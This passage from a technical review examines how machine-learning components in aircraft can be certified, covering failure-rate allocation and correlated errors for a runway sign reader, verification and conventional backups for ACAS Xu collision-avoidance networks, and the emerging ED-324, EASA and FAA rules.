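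Pilots have to look for signs themselves, so if the warning is missing they lose only a backup. Dmitriev and colleagues used the same reasoning to rate failures of their pilot's aid as minor. In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Pai also uses a minor rating, taken from an earlier analysis of the braking system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). The quantitative safety objective for a minor failure condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

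Engineers divide this objective among the possible causes. Pai's fault tree contains hardware failures, malfunctions of the cockpit warning system and errors by the learned component. It leaves out errors in the conventional software, as ARP4761 recommends. Pai acknowledges that including the learned component's errors departs from normal practice.

| Step | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
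| Minor failure condition | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Signs missed by the learned component | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| The same, with two signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |

The example assumes four-hour flights, so the overall limit is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight and the learned component gets a tenth of it. Pai states the last figure per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign before take-off and one after landing. An aircraft that passed eight signs per flight would need a limit four times as strict.

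### Twelve images of one sign

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the system must detect signs from up to 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Pai's detection window has 12 images, which is about ten per second.

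The learned component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least *K* of the 12 images, in any order, where *K* is the confirmation threshold. A low threshold catches more signs but causes more false warnings. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images, and that these errors are independent. About 11% of windows without a sign would then produce a false warning with *K* = 1, compared with fewer than one in a billion with *K* = 6.

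Let *p* be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of missing the sign altogether is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 13 − *K* to 12,

where *i* is the number of images in which the network misses the sign, and C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose those images from the 12. With *K* = 6, the component loses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. For *p* = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance.

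Solving the formula for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives the highest tolerable miss rate per image:

| Detections needed (*K*) | Misses that lose the sign | Tolerable miss rate, calculated | Pai's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 7 | 6 | 8.3% | 8.7% |

Pai solved the formula with a graph, which probably explains the small differences. At 17.7% and 8.7%, the component would miss about 2.4 and 2.5 signs in 10,000, slightly more than the objective allows. This does not affect the final requirements, which are a threshold of 6 and a miss rate of at most 10%. The correction to the 2024 study matters more. According to Pai, that study used a less suitable formula and allowed a miss rate of 19% with a threshold of 5. By the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice what the objective allows.

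Another of Pai's requirements is hard to apply. It limits the misses in a window to 18.7%, which allows at most two misses in 12 images. A network that misses 10% of images at random would almost never lose a sign, but it would break this limit in about 11% of windows by missing three or more images.

### When the images fail together

The 12 images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. A trained network that has stopped learning also gives the same answer every time for the same image, so running it again cannot correct an error.

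In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The chance of missing the sign is then *p*. At Pai's limit of 10%, the component would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance. Changing the threshold would not help, so the network would have to miss no more than one image in 5,000.

The argument fails even with much less correlation. Suppose a network misses one sign in 1,000 in all 12 of its images and finds every other sign in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.1%, a hundred times lower than Pai requires, but it misses five times as many signs as the objective allows.

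A mismatch between test images and real use can do similar damage. Suppose the test images contain no snow and the network misses 10% of them. In real use, one sign in 100 is partly covered by snow, and the network misses 60% of images of those signs. The average miss rate rises only to 10.5%, still below the tolerable 12.4%. But with a threshold of 6, the component misses about two-thirds of the snowy signs. Overall, it misses 67 signs in 10,000, or 33 times the allowance, even if the images of each sign are otherwise independent.

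The objective is also an average over all flights. If the network cannot recognise a faded sign at one airport, crews may never get a warning at that sign, even though the average looks acceptable.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent but offers two defences. The first is that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. This doesn't help much, because a network whose errors cluster can meet the limit per image and still fail the objective. The second, better defence is that Pai uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images. One of those requirements is the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, so a test on whole encounters would expose clustered errors.

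Demonstrating a failure rate of *r* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*r* trials without a failure, so such a test needs 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses. This would take a lot of taxiing but is possible, especially if a validated simulator supplies some of the encounters. The limit per image is useful during development for quickly rejecting networks that are clearly too weak.

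### The same calculation for a catastrophic condition

If nobody in the aircraft were watching for signs, and a missed sign could lead to a collision with a landing airliner, the failure condition would be catastrophic and the limit a million times stricter. In the table, only the severity changes. Pai's other assumptions, including a threshold of 6, stay the same.

| Severity | Allowance per sign | Tolerable miss rate per image if images are independent | Tolerable miss rate per image if all 12 fail together |
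|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3% | 1 in 50 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% | 1 in 5 billion |

Images of the same sign are not independent, because snow on the sign can make the network miss it in all seven. If they were independent, a network that missed 1.6% of them would be good enough for a catastrophic condition, and the prototype sign reader, which found more than 99% of the signs in its test images, would apparently qualify. But if the network misses the sign in all seven images together, a miss rate of 1% is 50 million times too high.

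*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) also compares image classifiers' error rates with a failure-rate target. The best classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are wrong on about one image in 100, even when allowed five guesses per image. A classifier that failed once in 100 million images would still be unusable in a car that could tolerate only one failure in a billion.

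The true figure for a sign reader lies between those in the last two columns, and only tests on whole encounters can show where. For the catastrophic case, those tests would have to cover 15 billion encounters without a miss.

The gap can be large at lower severities too. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that finds runways for an autonomous aircraft. They rate a missed runway as major and allow one failure in 10,000 approaches. In a worked example, which they deliberately stopped early, they estimated a failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they give is switching on the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they expect it to meet the limit. This shrinks the operational design domain without improving the network, and other equipment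 has to guide the aircraft up to that point.

### What bounds on generalisation can add

A network's generalisation error is its average error on all the images it could meet in use. Nobody can measure this directly, but a statistical bound can limit how far it is likely to be from the error on a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent images needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

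The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 1 in 1,000 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required 10% and the tolerable 12.4%. These values require 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, the chance that its true miss rate exceeds 11.2% is at most 1 in 1,000.

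This is useful evidence because it accounts for bad luck in the choice of test images without assuming anything about the pattern of errors. However, the images must come from the same conditions as in use and be independent, so developers would need 26,393 separate encounters with signs, not 2,200 encounters with 12 images each.

Durand and colleagues never put images from one landing into both the training set and the certification set, because a network could do well on images that are nearly identical to ones it has learned from. Their certification set has 3,488 real images from only nine flights. Even if the detector succeeded on all nine flights, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 28% of flights.

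Even with enough encounters, the bound covers only the miss rate per image. Converting it to a rate of missed signs still requires the binomial formula, which assumes independence. Testing whole encounters avoids that assumption and takes a similar amount of data, about 35,000 encounters without a miss for 99.9% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality is also inefficient for rare events, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. Developers who applied it directly to missed signs with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would need 380 million encounters. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could require less data.

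Developers cannot apply the same formula to the training images without correction, although Pai suggests using it to size both data sets. The formula assumes that the network was fixed before anyone saw the sample, but training chooses the network to fit the images. A simple correction is to count all the networks that training could have produced. For a network with 7.5 million parameters of 32 bits each, the size of SMIRK's detector, this raises the number of images required from 26,393 to almost 600 billion. More refined bounds exist, but using a separate test set is much easier.

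EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning includes bounds of this kind. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA proposes using performance measurements to estimate each failure probability conservatively, with a margin for the generalisation gap. It cautions that such errors are averages. It also says that designers who duplicate a function should check that the errors are uncorrelated. EASA has since released a proposed third issue of the guidance for consultation.

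In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical bounds to regulate AI in general. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability, a value judgement that people could then debate. A test would estimate an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. But the test starts with inputs that the system classifies correctly and measures how often small random changes make it fail. If the network already misses a sign in the original image, the calculation would not include that error. The method also assumes that certain scores are normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true.

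### Should a learned model have a failure rate?

Many safety engineers would object to the whole exercise. A trained network is software, they could argue, and its mistakes are systematic failures. ARP4761 admits only hardware failures as basic events in a fault tree, so a network belongs under development assurance like any other program. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, which suggests that aviation has managed well without failure rates for software. (The MCAS software does not contradict this, because it worked as specified.)

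Pai replies that the network may be deterministic, but its inputs vary unpredictably. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs on which the network is wrong. If those inputs make up 10% of the camera's images, the network fails 10% of the time. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives a different reason, that learned models are random by nature. That reason is less convincing for a network that has stopped learning, because the randomness in its training ends before it enters service.

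Pai's reply also applies to conventional software, as Butler and Finelli's formula showed in the 1990s. In practice, though, a carefully developed program usually fails too rarely for engineers to measure the rate, while a trained network still makes enough errors for them to count. If they know that the network misses one sign in 50 and leave this out of the fault tree, the calculated probability will be wrong by an amount they could have estimated.

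*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also derives a permitted error rate for learned components. It takes the permitted rate of dangerous failures for each safety integrity level from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety sensors, and divides it by how often the system uses the component. For example, if a dangerous error may happen once in 100,000 hours and the system needs ten measurements an hour, no more than one measurement in a million may be dangerously wrong. The paper's example assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, which may badly underestimate rare, large errors.

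*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) derives component targets from a fault tree for an underwater vehicle. It suggests basing the whole-system target on average human performance, which could help in fields that have no table of limits like aviation's.

The objection is stronger at the higher levels. Engineers cannot show that a network misses only one sign in 5 billion, so any such number in a fault tree would be a guess. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, and they consider a single learned channel unlikely to be acceptable for functions with moderate or higher safety requirements. EASA says the link between probabilities in machine learning and safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

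A measured rate also cannot replace development assurance. It does not show whether the labels were correct, whether the operational design domain was complete, or whether someone changed the network after the test. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues instead build structured arguments about how an AI-assisted runway alignment system could fail. A measured error rate could be one piece of evidence in such an argument, and there is little reason to leave it out for a minor condition like Pai's, where 15,000 encounters would be enough to test the objective.

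## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a conventional backup

For some neural networks, developers can list every error rather than estimate how often the network errs, as they must with a sign reader because nobody can test it on every possible picture. The best-known examples come from research on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a very large table, and researchers have trained networks to reproduce that table in much less memory. Because the table gives the correct advice for each of its entries, engineers can compare every entry with the network's answer and keep a conventional backup for the entries where the two differ.

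### A table too large for the aircraft

When a drone meets another aircraft, called the intruder, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, which means no turn is necessary, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The advisory depends on the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

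Engineers calculated the table in advance. They modelled how encounters develop, penalised near collisions and unnecessary turns, and gave each advisory a score in each state. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million states with five scores each. Modern computers can easily hold a table this size, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 MB to fit older certified hardware.

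| Version | Storage | Time per advisory, relative to the thinned table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | Hundreds of GB | Not given |
| Thinned table | Over 2 GB | 1 |
| One large network | 2.4 MB | 50 |
| 45 small networks | Under 3 MB | 0.97 |

The large network matched the table's advisory in 98% of all states, and in 90% to 94% of the states where the table's advisory was a turn. It was too slow, so Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for any given state.

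The published rates imply about 1,450 near mid-air collisions in 10 million simulated encounters with the final networks and 1,470 with the table, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier set of 45 networks had about 1,850, before the researchers changed the training data. They acknowledged that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

### Proving properties of the networks

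Each small network has 300 units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether any input leads to a forbidden answer. But there are about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of units that output zero, too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that fixes units only when it has to and rules out most combinations without examining them. It searches for an input that violates a stated property. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between table entries. These were the results for ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

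| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved |
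| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. If they are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other checks for consistent advisories | 1 each | Proved |

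For property 8, the algorithm took 11 hours to find a state in which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct this. They accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may be right, but an assessor would want to know why anyone had required the property. The program that produced the proofs used rounded arithmetic, and its developers could not guarantee that rounding never affected a result.

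In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) later checked the properties on the tables themselves. The table satisfies property 8, so the fault came from the network. But the tables violate property 5 when the previous advisory was a right turn, and property 7 when it was a weak turn. Katz and colleagues tested each of these properties on only one network, so the findings don't contradict each other. Still, when a table violates a property, someone has to decide which of the two is wrong. Boniol and colleagues also report violations of properties 1 and 2, but those properties concern scores, which their method does not store, so that comparison is less clear.

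None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the next state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the 45 networks would prevent every collision. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found the compressed prototype unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

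Formal verification had not closed this gap by August 2026, when Christensen and colleagues reviewed the field. They conclude that researchers had proved selected properties but not agreement with the whole table. They cite a 2023 comparison in which no tool was both complete, meaning it always reaches a definite answer, and able to handle large networks.

### Building the backup

Average accuracy does not show where these networks fail. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks and found that they matched the table in 92% to 99% of the states that need no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. Changes to the table may explain part of the disagreement, because the five tables in this test have about 450 million states in total and the 2018 version had 120 million.

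Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the table's answers wherever the network might be wrong. Their design works as follows:

1. Developers train the networks on the entire table. Overfitting is welcome, because the aim is to reproduce the table as closely as possible.
2. They divide the possible states into small boxes, with table entries at the corners.
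3. For each box, a verification program works out every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passes only if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the corners.
4. Developers store the boxes that fail, together with the table's answers for them. This store is the safety net.
5. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the aircraft follows the stored advisory, and otherwise it follows the network.

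If the answer at every corner of a box is "strong left", for example, the network must give that answer throughout the box. If the answer is "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either answer anywhere in the box.

To keep the calculation manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed they were already at similar heights. This left 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate tool settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools took 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The difficult boxes were mostly in the regions where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

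According to Christensen and colleagues, one version of this design needed about 122 MB for its networks and only 162 kB for the safety net. A version with larger, more accurate networks reduced the safety net to 39 kB but needed 218 MB for the networks, adding far more memory than it saved. Boniol and colleagues report that a hybrid needs 65 MB or more for each of the five tables, even with one input fixed, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks alone.

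Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed a certification argument for the hybrid in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. In their argument, the table is the specification, so checking the system against the whole table checks every requirement.

### The 2026 safety nets

Christensen and colleagues say a safety net requires inputs that developers can divide into a finite list of values, and a known correct answer for each combination. They tested the idea on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. A camera image meets neither condition in practice.

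The check covered the individual states in the table rather than boxes. In flight, a program rounds the measured state to the nearest of these and searches a list of known errors for that state. It runs the network only if the state is not on the list. The sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
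| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems match their tables in every listed state. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. Training on the best advisory alone, instead of all the scores, cut the typical number of corrections at least tenfold for smaller networks. The combined vertical system takes about 46 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor, so checking all 36.5 million vertical states would take less than half an hour.

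The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a 4 GiB table for the full system, but the simplified systems have far fewer states. A plain list with one byte per state would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets need. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS system to 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would also shrink the plain VCAS list to about 17 MiB.

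HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 220 km/h or so, whereas the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to about 1,100 km/h. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would give each network about 1.2 billion states and, at the same error rate, about 4 million corrections. At 21 bytes per correction, 40 networks would need about 3.5 GB, while a current flight management computer they cite has 512 MB. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a production version to be considerably larger.

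### What the backup does to the assurance level

A wrong turn could steer a drone into another aircraft, so the collision avoidance function needs a high design assurance level. With a safety net, the conventional parts can meet that level while the network meets a lower one. The arrangement resembles a controller with an independent monitor, but a monitor checks the controller's behaviour in flight, whereas a safety net only protects against errors that developers found beforehand. In states where they found none, the aircraft follows the network without a backup.

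The list of errors must therefore be complete. If the comparison program skipped a range of distances, the system would still use the network there, and the network's errors would go undetected in flight, so the comparison program needs as much scrutiny as the software on the aircraft.

The switch must be equally dependable. It has to round the state correctly, reject values outside the tested range and find the right table entry every time. It cannot detect a false sensor reading, because a wrong distance also leads to the wrong table entry.

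The network must also give the same answers in flight as it did in the comparison. A different processor may round numbers differently, which could change the result when two advisories have almost equal scores. Developers can repeat the full comparison on the type of computer used in the aircraft, but they must still build the code that runs the network to the high level. The lower level is easiest to justify for the training, because once developers have checked every answer, it matters little how the weights were produced or that nobody can interpret them.

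Even a perfect safety net can only reproduce the table's advisories. If the table gives a dangerous advisory in some state, the aircraft will follow it, just as the MCAS software followed its specification.

The 2026 safety nets also leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu uses when there are several intruders or the sensors are uncertain. If the best advisory is a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, the system has to compare the scores to find the least dangerous compromise. It cannot do this if it has stored only the best advisory for each intruder.

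### Doing without the network

Developers who know the correct answer for every state may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. When different paths lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram stores those questions only once.

Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and every state kept its original advisory. On four small computers that could fly on a drone, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds per answer, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The generated program has about 1.5 million lines of code, but Boniol and colleagues checked its output against every table entry.

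The diagrams also leave out the scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time. For a single intruder, they support Salay and Czarnecki's advice to write a conventional program whenever developers can specify the requirement completely. The case for a network with a safety net would be stronger if the network preserved the scores in less memory than an exact method, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this.

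## European and industry rules for learned components in aircraft

Engineers can check a collision avoidance network against a table of correct answers, but no such table exists for a network that interprets camera images. Developers of image networks therefore need rules for the data and the training, which DO-178C does not contain. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting an industry standard for these rules, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA is writing guidance and regulations, while the FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant separately. Neither the committee nor EASA is ready to accept a learned component at design assurance level (DAL) A or B.

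### The machine learning constituent

The committee began work in 2019 and published a statement of concerns about the existing standards in 2021. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, those standards assume that engineers work from written requirements, that people design software for other people to understand, and that source code traces to the requirements. These assumptions do not hold for a trained network, so it cannot meet some of DO-178C's objectives at level C.

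The draft standard applies assurance to a machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat these as a single entity. In the runway sign reader, the constituent might include a program that shrinks the camera image, the network, and a program that merges overlapping boxes. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single one.

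The boundary matters because errors can arise between the parts. Suppose the training software shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the program on the aircraft keeps every fourth pixel. Both programs meet their own requirements and the network's code is an exact copy, yet thin letters break up and the network misses the sign. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot tell whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one by checking each item separately, so they have to test the combination.

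The table lists the main steps in the draft process, with illustrative tasks for the sign reader.

| Step | Task for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | Set the acceptable miss rate and the operational design domain; decide what processing surrounds the network |
| Data management | Collect and label images; divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| Model design | Choose, train and tune the network |
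| Validation | Check that the requirements themselves are correct and complete |
| Verification | Check the data and the trained network against the requirements |
| Implementation | Turn the network into software under DO-178C, or hardware under its counterpart DO-254, and test the whole constituent |

Validation should have caught a mistake in the 2023 sign reader, whose data requirements covered distances too short for the aircraft to stop in.

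As under ARP4754, engineers first assess how severe a failure would be, and the resulting level determines which objectives apply and which documents the developers must produce. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, so the model has no failure rate like a relay's. But the committee also describes its approach as based on performance, with thresholds and accepted errors. The two positions are compatible only because the requirement can include the accepted errors. If the requirement allows the network to miss 10% of images, a network that misses 9% is correct, though someone still has to justify the 10%, as Pai did.

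### Limits of the first issue

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The model must also stop learning before it enters service, so that it remains the model the developers tested. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for a second issue.

The strictest level the draft standard covers is DAL C. For ground systems such as air traffic control, the limits are assurance level (AL) 3 and software assurance level (SWAL) 2, where 1 is the strictest level on both scales. If the hazard assessment leads to a stricter level, developers cannot use the standard.

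The committee's reason is that machine learning is new to aviation, and it wants to keep the uncertainties away from functions where an error would do the most harm. It calls this approach incremental and cautious. A more practical reason, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the committee, in which regulators take part, works by consensus and has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

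The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then invited public comments (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on use cases, meant to show developers how to apply the standard, has slipped by a year to June 2027. Manufacturers can prepare for ED-324 but cannot cite it as an agreed standard until it is published.

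### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a development process as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. In a joint project published in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera-based landing system, added a second V for machine learning, making a W.

For a network that finds runways, developers start by specifying the runways, weather and distances it must handle. They collect images that cover those conditions, train the network and test it on images it has not seen, which completes the first V. In the second V, they convert the trained network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, test it there and check the result against the original requirements. The committee has adopted the same two-V structure for ED-324.

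EASA calls the evidence from this process learning assurance. It should show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of the objectives. Developers must measure performance on independent data, quantify how much worse the network might perform in service, and show that converting it for the aircraft did not degrade it. They must also be able to trace each version of a model back to its data and training run. After an incident, this lets investigators check whether, say, a batch of images was mislabeled, though it does not explain what a weight does.

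EASA has developed these ideas in a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. Issue 01, from December 2021, covered AI that assists people. Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and added AI that acts under human oversight. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

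### Two scales for one sign reader

The concept papers grade an application by its assurance level and by an AI level, which describes how much people leave to the machine. At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background.

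The three proposed uses of the runway sign reader show how the scales work together. The DALs come from Dmitriev and colleagues, and the AI levels follow from EASA's definitions.

| Use | DAL | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to a pilot who keeps looking outside | D | 1 |
| Warns about a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if the crew do not react | C | 2 |
| Steers an aircraft with no pilot on board | B or A | 3 |

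EASA requires a full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics for every application. The depth of the remaining evidence varies with both scales. Developers of the pilot's aid need the lightest learning assurance and must make sure pilots understand what the system can and cannot read.

In the second use, the higher DAL calls for stronger evidence that the network finds signs, and the higher AI level calls for separate evidence that the crew can understand and override the system in time. If the system brakes for a sign that isn't there while the aircraft is crossing a runway in use, the pilots have to recognise the mistake and release the brakes within seconds. A more accurate network would make such errors less frequent but would not help the pilots respond to them.

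The third use is outside EASA's limit because of its DAL. Its AI level would not rule it out in principle, since the proposed Issue 03 covers Level 3.

EASA needs separate scales for a network's authority and the consequences of its failure because the two often, but not always, rise together. A network that highlights the edges of a runway for a pilot landing in fog is only Level 1, yet a false edge could cause a crash. A network that controls the cabin temperature by itself has more authority, but its mistakes would only make passengers uncomfortable.

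ED-324 uses only the assurance level, because the committee left human factors and information security out of scope. A developer who followed only ED-324 would have no objectives that distinguish a component that advises the pilot from one that brakes the aircraft. EUROCAE plans separate reports on human factors and security, which are also due at the end of 2026.

EASA and the committee set the same limit for aircraft but not for ground systems, where EASA excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2 and the draft standard allows them. A developer could therefore follow ED-324 fully and still be unable to get an AL 3 tool for air traffic controllers approved in Europe. EASA initially accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, only up to DAL D.

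### From guidance to European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. It applies them directly to some products. For others, including aircraft, it relies mainly on existing sector laws to incorporate them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose, so EASA has to write the detailed rules.

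EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, on 10 November 2025. An NPA (notice of proposed amendment) is a draft that EASA consults on before changing its rules. This one covers data-driven systems at AI Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA confirms in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical a learned component may be and rules out learning during operation.

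The general specifications need a second proposal to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other fields. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but as of September 2026 EASA had neither responded to them nor issued the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In the meantime, EASA can set conditions for individual projects based on the concept papers.

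The delay to ED-324 makes this harder because regulators usually state what developers must achieve and then accept an industry standard as one way of achieving it, as they do with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time for the new rules.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The agency plans to use existing certification processes wherever they work and to develop new methods through real projects, beginning with advisory functions at DAL D. Like EASA, it distinguishes "learned" models, which no longer change, from "learning" models, and it will start with learned ones. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers. EASA's term for its upper Level 2, "human-AI teaming",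 fits poorly with that advice.

When an applicant proposes something the existing rules do not cover, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence required in a document called an issue paper. This lets the FAA learn from actual designs before it writes general rules. It also leaves the next applicant with less guidance, especially since issue papers often contain confidential details.

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it emphasises how developers build a model more than how the finished model behaves. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described characteristics that developers should measure on the deployed system. For the sign reader, these would include how closely its outputs match the labels, how large its errors are likely to be on new images, how confident developers can be in that estimate, and how much a small change in the image changes the output. Developers would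 also have to show that their data cover all valid inputs and find out what the network does with inputs outside its domain.

SMIRK's developers followed a detailed process and still produced a system that often ignored a construction worker, which supports the FAA's concern. But measurements of the finished system are reliable only if the test images represent real use, and developers need a sound data process to get such images. The FAA's characteristics would therefore work better as an addition to ED-324 than as a replacement.

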